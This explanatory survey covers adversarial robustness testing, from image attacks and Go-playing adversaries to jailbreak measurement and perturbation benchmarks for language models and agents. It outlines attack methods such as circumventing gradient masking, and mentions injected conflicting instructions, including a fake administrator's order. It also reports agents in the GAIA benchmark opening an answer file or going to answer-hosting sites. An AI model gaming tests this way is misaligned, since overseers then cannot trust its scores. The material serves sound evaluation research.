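This method, projected gradient descent, works because thousands of tiny effects add up. Suppose that changing any one number in the picture by 1 moves the model's score for the right answer by 0.001. If the attacker moves each of the 3,072 numbers up or down by 8 at random, most of the effects cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.4. If every number moves in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by almost 25. In a real network, these harmful directions shift as the picture changes, so the attacker must recalculate them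 after each step.

### Defences that hid the gradient

A defence can stop this search without making the model more robust, which researchers call gradient masking. For example, a designer might round the pixel values before they reach the network. Most tiny changes then have no effect on the rounded picture, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction to follow. The harmful changes still exist, but the search can't find them.

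*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers had argued, without a mathematical proof, that these defences could withstand an attacker with white-box access. Seven of the nine relied on hidden gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those seven completely and one partly, while keeping to the limits on the attacker that each defence's designers had set.

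The attackers needed a different method for each way of hiding the gradient. Some defences cleaned up the picture with a step that had no usable gradient. The cleaned picture looked much like the original, so the attackers calculated the gradient as if the step did nothing. Other defences changed the picture at random, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many random versions. A third kind used such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became enormous, so the attackers reformulated the search to avoid the chain.

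Under these attacks, the six broken defences kept between 0% and 9% accuracy, not counting any extra protection their designers had added. The seventh kept 55% on handwritten digits. The two defences that did not hide gradients both used adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers for the attacked pictures. One kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, and the other kept 15% at about half that limit.

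Athalye and colleagues also list five signs of a hidden gradient:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- An attack without access to the model's internals does better than one with full access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some pictures, although it could replace the whole picture.
- Random guessing finds harmful changes that the gradient search missed.
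- Raising the limit does not make the attack succeed more often.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five checks for gradient obfuscation miss some cases, so a defence can pass them all and still fail against an attack designed for it. Other researchers had begun to treat passing the checks as proof that a defence was sound.

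### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Part of the problem was that designers chose and tuned the attacks on their own defences, and a badly tuned attack makes a defence look better. AutoAttack removes this choice by running the same four attacks on every model, with no settings to tune. The first two are gradient searches that adjust their own step size and differ in how they measure error. The third looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients, so hiding gradients doesn't protect a model from it. Each attack runs only on the pictures on which the previous ones failed, and a picture counts towards a model's score only if all four fail.

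RobustBench is a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. Its 2021 version had more than 120 entries, and almost all of the models had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than their designers had reported. The organisers run the test, and entrants must normally publish a paper and hand over the trained model. The rules exclude models whose gradients are generally zero, models that behave randomly, and models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify a picture. Such designs often defeat standard attacks without being much more robust. A randomised defence therefore can't enter even if it works. Croce and colleagues accept this drawback because they consider a reliable score more important than an open contest, and they plan to relax the rules if someone develops a reliable standard test for the excluded kinds of model.

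One model satisfied the rules and still got a misleading score. Its designers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack lowered to 18.5%. Square Attack found many harmful changes that the gradient searches had missed, one of the five warning signs. The organisers then ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, and robust accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now raises a flag whenever Square Attack lowers the result of the gradient searches by more than 0.2 percentage points. RobustBench also lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has obtained for each model, next to the AutoAttack score.

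That lowest figure often depends on adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs for a particular defence after studying how it works. They remain necessary because AutoAttack is public and never changes. A designer who keeps adjusting a defence until AutoAttack fails may end up with one that works only against those four attacks. Designers' own adaptive attacks are also unreliable as a check. Croce and colleagues cite a study that broke many defences whose designers had already tested them with adaptive attacks.

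Even an accurate score applies to only one threat model. A model that withstands small changes to every pixel may still fail if the attacker rotates the picture or covers part of it with a sticker.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

Go is a clear example of a success rate overstating capability. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to surround territory and capture the other's stones by enclosing them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. It searches ahead before each move, and the number of visits in a search is roughly the number of positions it examines. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

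Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary could make only legal moves. It could run KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to its weights. It learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo, so it got better at beating KataGo in particular rather than at Go in general.

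The first adversary got KataGo to end the game early by passing. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search ahead. The researchers then added a rule to prevent such passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They trained a second adversary against the protected program, and it exploited a different weakness by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then enclosing the ring and capturing it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

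This second adversary beat the original KataGo in 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs, who don't make KataGo's mistake.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a huge advantage. In ordinary play, the human receives the extra stones. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the leading professional Shin Jin-seo became the first player to win an official game against KataGo, with a two-stone handicap in Shin's favour.

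Many players had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. Additional ordinary games would probably not have exposed it, because a strong opponent has no reason to play the adversary's odd moves.

### Training a defence and attacking again

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions containing such rings. By May 2023, the ring adversary won none of 50 games against the updated program, even at 32 visits. The researchers then trained the adversary further against the updated versions, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

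In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and added two of their own. For the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes small areas of the board and gradually combines the results, with a vision transformer, which can compare distant areas directly. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

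| Defence | New adversary | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| More practice of this kind, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
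| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from capturing back. All the other attacks in the table use some form of ring. People find the variations about equally easy to handle, but a program that had learned to deal with one often failed against another.

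The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary, for example, won only 4% of games once the program searched 4,096 positions per move, and training the adversary further did not help. But when Tseng and colleagues let the attacker adapt, every defence lost a large share of games at some superhuman or top-human level of play. The vision transformer's result suggests that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

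Go has no natural equivalent of the 8/255 limit, so Tseng and colleagues needed other definitions of robustness. They ask whether an opponent can make the program commit a losing blunder that a person would avoid, how much computing it takes to train a winning adversary, and how much extra search protects the program. On the second measure, the adversary that won 81% of games took less than 5% of the computing used to train its victim.

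A later network design looks more promising, but its test was weaker. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers. In 720 games against the original ring adversary, played from 24 openings that already contained a ring, their network lost 23.9%, compared with 70.4% for a purely convolutional one. They did not train a new adversary against their network, and KataGo's own defence had also worked well until someone trained a new adversary against it. In 2026 KataGo released transformer networks, which AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* describes as significantly stronger at analysis, but greater strength in ordinary play is not evidence that they would withstand a newly trained adversary.

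### Attacks on language models

Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a serious crime. An attack meant to get the model to answer anyway is often called a jailbreak. Testers usually take a list of harmful requests, let the attacker rewrite or add to them, and report the attack success rate, the share of requests for which the attack produced a harmful answer.

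Researchers have not agreed on a limit to the changes an attacker may make to a text. The number of changed words is a poor guide to whether the meaning has changed, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it. Most tests therefore let the attacker write almost anything, so the result depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that one widely used automated attack needs 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the network) for each request at its default settings, while another needs at most 60 replies from the model. Studies often compare such attacks without allowing each the same amount of computation. Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of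 succeeding at least once. Testers often have the model always choose its most probable next word, which removes the variation between repeated attempts and can make the model look safer than it is in use.

Researchers must then decide whether each answer is harmful, and most use another model as the judge because human judgement is expensive. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on more than five million answers and found that the measured success rate of a particular attack could differ by up to 25% depending on the judge. Mistakes also accumulate over repeated attempts. A judge that wrongly labels 1% of safe answers as harmful has a 63% chance of reporting at least one false success in 100 attempts.

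Technical details that papers often omit can affect measured robustness as much as a new defence does. Beyer and colleagues ran the same attack on the same model under several reasonable settings of details such as the prompt format and the model's numerical precision. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Sampling error adds further uncertainty, because the usual test sets have only 100 to 500 requests and some studies use as few as 40. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small test sets make research faster and cheaper, and are adequate when the effect is large.

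A model can achieve a low attack success rate, even zero, by refusing every request. Testers can check for this by including harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to stab a balloon so that it pops. Many studies of defences omit this check.

As with images and Go, a defence may work only against the attacks it was built for. Beyer and colleagues discuss a defence that trained a model against a single automated attack. The model resisted similar attacks fairly well but remained vulnerable to one that worked differently. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) tested several defended models on fixed prompts and with attacks that adapted to each model. The adaptive attacks generally succeeded more often, partly because one had full access to the model.

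### AI systems as attackers and judges

AI systems already do much of this testing. In some automated attacks, one language model writes a prompt, reads the reply and tries again, while another judges the result. The Non-cooperative Games study trained a model specifically to write attacks. The Go adversaries are also AI systems, and during training they found weaknesses that human players had missed for years.

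People still choose the harmful requests, set the attacker's budget and decide what counts as success. They also need to check the judges, because a new defence can change how a model writes, and a judge may misclassify the unfamiliar answers. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking a sample of answers by hand, for example 100, for every new attack or defence.

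## How are language models tested on reworded, altered and repeated questions?

Most people use a language model without trying to attack it, but they still make typing errors, phrase the same request in different ways and repeat questions on other days. Testers imitate this behaviour with three test designs, which a simple arithmetic question can illustrate.

| Design | Example, starting from "Pens cost £2 each. How much do 6 pens cost?" | Right answer |
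|---|---|---|
| Edit that keeps the answer | "Pens cost £2 eahc. What would I pay for 6?" | Still £12 |
| Edit that changes the answer | "Pens cost £2 each. How much do 7 pens cost?" | £14 |
| Repetition | The original question, five times | £12 every time |

A model can pass the first kind of test by ignoring most of the question, so testers also need edits that change the answer. A contrast set is a group of nearly identical items with different right answers. For a program that labels film reviews as positive or negative, one set might contain "There is hardly a dull scene" and "There is hardly a good scene". A program that only looks for negative words gets both wrong. The sentences about the doctor and the actor in HANS work similarly. Under a strict scoring rule, a model passes a set only if it gets every item right, so guessing rarely earns credit.

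### AdvGLUE and invalid edits

By 2021 models had passed the human baselines on both GLUE and SuperGLUE. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) turned five of GLUE's nine tasks into a harder test called AdvGLUE. They used 14 attack methods, some automatic and some based on human-written examples. The automatic ones swap words for synonyms or misspellings ("fo01ish" for "foolish"), restructure sentences or add irrelevant material. In one item, adding a random web link to the end of a question reversed the models' answer.

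An automatic edit can easily change the meaning, so the team filtered the results. They designed each edit to make one of three models answer wrongly and kept it only if the other two also answered wrongly. They also dropped edits that changed more than 15% of the words. Five online workers who had passed a training round then answered each remaining item. An item stayed in the test only if at least four workers agreed and their answer matched the original label.

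About 90% of the automatic edits failed somewhere in this process. Automatic filters removed 60–80% of the edits before anybody had judged their meaning, so the paper's detailed breakdown does not support its abstract, which describes all the failed edits as changing the meaning or misleading people. At least half of the edits that people judged were also unusable, 30–40% because the workers disagreed and another 20–30% because the right answer had changed. Without the filtering, the test would have penalised models for correctly answering questions whose answers had changed.

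| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 |
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 |

Five of the six models scored within three points of each other on GLUE but were spread across 19 points on AdvGLUE, where the GLUE leader came fifth. The AdvGLUE scores are low partly because the team kept automatic edits that had already fooled versions of BERT and RoBERTa, so they don't show how often a typing error misleads a model in ordinary use. Human accuracy was high, at 85–92%, partly because the team kept only items on which at least four out of five people agreed.

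### GSM-Symbolic's templates

A tester can change the numbers in an arithmetic question and calculate the new answer automatically. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into templates. For example, a question might ask how many kiwis Oliver has if he picks 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Its template replaces the name, the fruit and the numbers with variables, and the answer with the formula *a* + *b* + 2*a*. Templates also set conditions, such as requiring a division to give a whole number. The team generated 50 versions of each question, enough for 50 test sets of 100 questions.

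GSM-Symbolic tested 25 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on grade-school math questions with the names and numbers changed. Most did worse on the new versions than on the originals, although for some, including GPT-4o, the drop was negligible. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Scores also varied between sets of new versions, with a gap between best and worst of more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini.

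Adding a clause that sounds relevant but isn't caused much larger drops in accuracy. In the kiwi question, the clause was that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. The right total is still 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such clauses lowered Phi-3-mini's accuracy by more than 65% and also significantly lowered that of o1-preview, one of the strongest models of the time.

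Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models cannot reason logically and instead reproduce steps from their training data. The kiwi mistake fits this hypothesis, but it also has a more ordinary explanation. School problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so a model (or a pupil) may assume that the number of small kiwis affects the answer.

### Wide margins and harder sums

The variation between test sets looks less striking after allowing for sampling error. If a model randomly answers one question in five incorrectly, its score on 100 questions has a standard error of four points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart. The gaps of 12 and 15 points show that models solved some versions of a question and failed others, but occasional random errors could cause this as easily as an inability to reason.

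The drop from the original questions is also uncertain because there were only 100 original questions. At 80% accuracy, that gives a margin of error of about eight points. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models. Its analysis accounts for some questions being harder than others in every version, which means that 5,000 versions of 100 questions provide much less evidence than 5,000 separate questions. It found a statistically significant change in accuracy for only eight of the 20 models. The other 12 may still have been affected, since a test based on 100 questions can easily miss a drop of a few points.

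Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions tended to have larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had meant to keep the ranges similar. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, so a model could do worse on the new versions even if it hadn't memorised the originals. Controlling for the size of the numbers explained half of the remaining significant cases.

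The causes seem to differ between models. For five of the eight affected models, the drop was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats, two of which had the model write a short program to do the calculation. Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine the irrelevant clauses, which produced the largest drops, so their criticism does not apply to those drops.

### Newer models and other kinds of change

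In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) changed the numbers in questions but kept them small. Their software works out the formula behind a question, chooses new numbers, rewrites the text and recalculates the answer. They tested DeepSeek-R1 70B, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 120B, which are open-weight models that anyone can download. Accuracy fell by 12 to 26 points on GSM8K questions but mostly stayed near or above 98% on two collections of shorter, more regular problems.

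The GSM8K figures probably exaggerate the effect of new numbers. Barker and colleagues altered only questions that a model had already answered correctly, so a random error on the altered version counts as a drop, and no lucky correct answer can offset it. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the problem disappeared with the models of 2024.

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, used the same 100 questions as GSM-Symbolic to compare many kinds of change. The study has 4,473 altered questions in seven families, each with five levels:

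- Three families change the surface, through rewording, typing errors or layout.
- Two add irrelevant facts or other unnecessary text.
- One adds conflicting instructions, from a mild suggestion to use the wrong operation up to a fake administrator's order.
- One makes the question unanswerable, for example by removing a necessary number or adding an impossible premise.

The study tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and the small open-weight model Phi-4-mini, all well behind the best models of late 2026. For each family, Golsefid recorded the collapse point, the lowest level at which accuracy fell below 80% of the model's baseline. For example, a model that gets 95% of the unaltered questions right collapses when its accuracy falls below 76%.

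The stronger models still performed well after surface changes to the questions. Added text sharply reduced GPT-4o mini's performance but had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Conflicting instructions sharply reduced the performance of all four models. All four also did badly on questions with impossible premises, calculating an answer instead of pointing out the problem. They were much better at detecting missing information or invented evidence.

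Adding an impossible premise to a problem changes the right response, so it tests whether a model detects the change. The weakness under conflicting instructions is harder to interpret. Golsefid counts only the answer to the original problem as correct, but a model that follows a final line telling it to disregard the problem may be doing what the user asked. Whether this is a failure depends on who wrote the line, which the model may be unable to determine.

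### Brittlebench's perturbations and variance analysis

GSM-Symbolic and Golsefid's study cover school arithmetic. *Brittlebench* edits questions from eight existing benchmarks, including science, logic and programming questions, without changing their answers. Its edits fall into four groups. Word edits include typing errors, extra spaces, and merged or split words. Padding puts characters such as quotation marks or blank lines before and after the question. Augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase. Paraphrasing rewords the question.

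GPT-5 judged 2,400 examples of the four riskiest word edits to check that the questions could still be answered. It found five in which crucial information was missing. Three people judged a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 94% of the time.

The table gives the average loss over six multiple-choice benchmarks, in percentage points. Each figure is for the most damaging edit in its group.

| Model | Word edits | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
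|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The largest average loss was about 21%, for the smallest Llama model on padded questions. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025, lost far less to padding but about as much to word edits as the open-weight models did. The word edits are severe, though, because the typing-error program by default gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, far more than most people would leave in a message. The paraphrases may have been too mild a test, because GPT-4o wrote them and may have made the questions clearer.

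*Brittlebench* also estimates how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the form of the question. Let *p* be the share of a question's versions that the model gets right. The total variance then has two parts:

- Item variance is the variance of *p* from question to question. It is high when some questions are reliably easy and others reliably hard.
- Prompt variance is the average of *p*(1 − *p*). It is high when the model gets some versions of a question right and others wrong.

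The brittleness score is prompt variance divided by total variance. It was roughly half for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones.

The online shop's two systems both have a success rate of 90%, so each has a total variance of 0.09. System A fails on the same requests however the customer words them, so its brittleness is zero. System B fails at random on one request in ten, so its brittleness is 100%, even if wording has no effect on it. *Brittlebench* ran each version only once, so it cannot separate random failures from sensitivity to wording, and the paper treats its prompt variance as an upper limit on the effect of the edits. Brittleness is also a share of total variance, so a model that hardly ever fails can still score high.

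The edits also changed how models ranked. A single type of edit altered the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, including cases where two neighbours with nearly equal scores swapped places. Rank correlations, which are 1 when two rankings are identical, averaged about 0.9 for split words and for spaces around punctuation, roughly what two swaps between neighbours would produce. They were about 0.65 for padding with quotation marks or blank lines, which means the order changed considerably.

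### Wrong answers or wrong format?

Hua and colleagues (2025) argue that much apparent sensitivity to wording comes from rigid answer matching. For example, if the right option is "B. Canberra" and the grading program accepts only the letter B, a model that answers "Canberra" gets no credit. If a different layout leads the model to write the city instead of the letter, its measured accuracy falls although its knowledge has not changed.

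This objection could apply to parts of *Brittlebench*, which tells models to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter. Padding a question with quotation marks and blank lines does not change what it is about, so a large drop in score might partly reflect answers in an unexpected form. A tester could test this by having people, or a model they have checked, mark the same answers by meaning.

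Matching probably doesn't explain the whole loss. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out its reasoning before answering, the average loss from the most damaging word edits shrank only from 2.8 points to 2.4. A GPT-5 judge also rated the reasoning as worse on the edited questions. The format is also sometimes part of the task. If a company's software accepts only a letter, a model that writes out the correct city instead will cause an error.

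### Repetition and Humanity's First Exam

Language models now contribute to research mathematics but sometimes fail at simple tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a test of such tasks. It combines repetition with small variations, as *Humanity's First Exam* by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) explains. The test has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family consists of a seed question and three variations in wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. In one question, models must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, they must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

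The seed questions are easy questions chosen partly because models got them wrong, so they are not a random sample. The team began with social media posts about elementary mistakes by language models, and used these and other examples to define 23 narrow abilities, such as counting objects. They then wrote new questions for each ability. A question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was easy to explain, that people could solve it without special knowledge, and that a leading model's failure would seem absurd. In all, 321 seeds qualified, more than the final test uses.

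Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. Their main score, family pass^4, extends pass^4 from one question to a family of four variants, so a model must get every variant right on every attempt. The top five models got 96–98% of questions right on a single attempt. All five scored 100% on the more lenient family pass@4, so they could solve these tasks at least some of the time, but they averaged 85.8% on family pass^4.

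To pass a family, a model must answer all four questions correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. If a model had a 97% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, it would pass only about 61% of families. If it instead got every answer wrong in 3% of families and every answer right in the rest, it would pass 97%. The leading models passed 85.8% on average, between these two figures, so their errors cluster in particular families but are not confined to tasks they can never do.

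In *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, Rojas (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon. With 136 families, a score near 92% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so a small lead is weak evidence that one model is better than another. Differences across all 18 models were much larger, with the gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 ranging from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

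The team chose seeds that models had answered wrongly, so a score of 92.4% does not mean that the model fails on 8% of everyday tasks. The selection was fairly mild, however, since a question qualified with just one mistake in 20 attempts, four by each of five models. The team chose the seeds in May and June 2026 using older models, so newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra were not guaranteed to fail.

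Most of the remaining failures involve pictures. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 58% of the questions (316 of 544) include an image, but errors of visual perception account for 73% of wrong answers. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to how consistently a model answers text-only questions.

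Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the questions private to limit contamination. It is also running a public contest until 15 December 2026 for everyday questions that current models get wrong. Adding such questions would keep the test difficult, but scores from different editions would no longer be directly comparable.

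## How are software agents and robots tested when conditions change?

An agent or a robot works through many steps, and each action affects what it faces next. Besides the wording of a request, a tester can therefore change the tools an agent calls, the records it reads, the rules it follows or, for a robot, the position of a camera.

### τ-bench and repeated conversations

Yao and colleagues modelled τ-bench on customer service. In each task, a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, an exchange or a new delivery address, and the agent under test replies. The agent has company rules to follow and tools for reading and changing the company's records. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the records with the correct final state, so an agent that promises a refund but never issues it fails.

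The benchmark has a retail part and an airline part. *CAST* (2026) reports that the retail part has 115 tasks, set in a shop with 500 customers and 1,000 orders. The agent has 15 tools there, seven of which can change the records.

A language model plays the customer, so the conversation can differ each time the tester repeats a task. The pass^k score therefore reflects both how the agent handles differences in the customer's wording and the agent's own randomness. Either could explain GPT-4o's low pass^8 on the retail tasks.

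Later versions of τ-bench vary the customer more. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), τ²-bench adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools, as when a support agent talks someone through a repair. Another extension, τ-trait, gives the simulated customers different personalities.

### Rewording, new formats and faults

The latest version of the study by Rabanser and colleagues covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, with short answers that a program can mark. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because another team had found errors in the other 24. Dropping the faulty tasks raised accuracy considerably, but with so few tasks left, the margin of error is about 15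 points at 80% accuracy.

They ran every task five times unchanged to measure consistency, and then made three kinds of change. For the first, GPT-4o rewrote each request five times in the style of a hurried person, with abbreviations and typos. The second changed the format of data but not its content, so that a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM and a field called "flight_number" became "flightNumber". The third gave each tool call a 0.2 probability of triggering a fault, most often a timeout or a server error.

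The fault test is milder than that figure suggests. In the published pseudocode, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent receives an error. The first retry has a 30% chance of success, the second 50% and the third 70%. Only about a tenth of faults remain after all three, so the agent would receive an error on roughly 2% of calls. An agent that makes ten calls per task would receive at least one error in about a fifth of its tasks. If every such error caused the task to fail, its score would be about 0.8.

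Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public results page, lists scores for all 15 agents. Each of the three robustness scores is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its accuracy under unchanged conditions, capped at 1.

| Measure | Lowest agent | Middle agent | Highest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 52.8% | 80.0% |
| Consistency of outcome over five runs | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
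| Robustness to faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to format changes | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Most models scored close to the maximum on robustness to faults and format changes. Although there were few faults, a score of 1.00 still means that agents usually recovered from the ones they met. But the format changes were tidy, and Rabanser and colleagues point out that they did not test larger disruptions, such as a company moving to a different database.

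Consistency stayed low. An agent would get the middle score of 0.70 if it had the same result in all five runs on about half its tasks and a four-to-one split on the rest. Agents tended to take the same types of action on every run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a task.

The models differed more in how they handled rewording than in how they handled faults or format changes. Most of the leading models lost little performance on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's airline tools allow only a few sensible actions, whereas an agent that slightly misreads a GAIA question can run a completely different web search. Some of the loss may also come from bad paraphrases, because the automatic filter removed formatting debris and very short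 versions but would not catch a change of meaning.

### Did reliability really lag behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability by averaging the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. They report safety separately so that a good average doesn't hide rare disasters. Over 24 months of model releases, they found that overall reliability rose only slightly while accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

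Reliability still lags behind accuracy, but by less than the raw figures imply, because the lowest reliability score is much higher than the lowest accuracy score. The least accurate agent completes one task in six but has a reliability of 0.69, partly because an agent that always fails a task counts as consistent on it. The most reliable agent scores 0.87, which is 58% of the way from 0.69 to a perfect score. The most accurate agent is 76% of the way from the lowest accuracy to a perfect score. Most models also handled the faults and format changes too well to leave room for improvement, which limits gains in the overall reliability score.

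The tracker's four newest entries, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, are clearly more accurate than earlier models. Their reliability improved a little on τ-bench, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. The study does not include the strongest models of late 2026, which came out later.

For this update, Princeton also repaired the GAIA test. Before the repair, agents could open a file that contained the answers, and many went straight to a website that hosts the answers. A missing software component also made agents fail every task that involved a spreadsheet. GAIA results from before and after the repair are therefore hard to compare.

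### False and missing information

In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle outdated rules, wrong tool descriptions and other problems that, unlike a timeout, produce no error message. They altered either the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier work, or the description of a tool. In each of these four, they removed something necessary, added something irrelevant or made something false, which gives 12 kinds of change.

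The study used 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers professional work in banking, consulting and law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon has long tasks across ordinary software applications and grades each one as pass or fail. Ten models attempted every task once in its original form and once with each kind of change.

When information is missing, the agent should also behave differently. The altered version of one task, about a company takeover, left out a figure needed to value the deal. The correct answer stayed the same, but the agent had to get the figure by asking a simulated user.

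The table shows seven of the ten models.

| Model | APEX-Agents, original | APEX-Agents, changed | Toolathlon, original | Toolathlon, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 16.0 | 8.3 |
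| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |

All ten models lost points on both benchmarks. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both originally scored 64.0 on APEX-Agents, but Hunyuan lost about 10 points on the changed tasks and Qwen lost almost 28. The tie may be luck, since a score from 25 single attempts can have a margin of error of up to 19 points. The scores on changed tasks average 300 attempts and are steadier, so the 18-point gap between the two models is more trustworthy than their tie.

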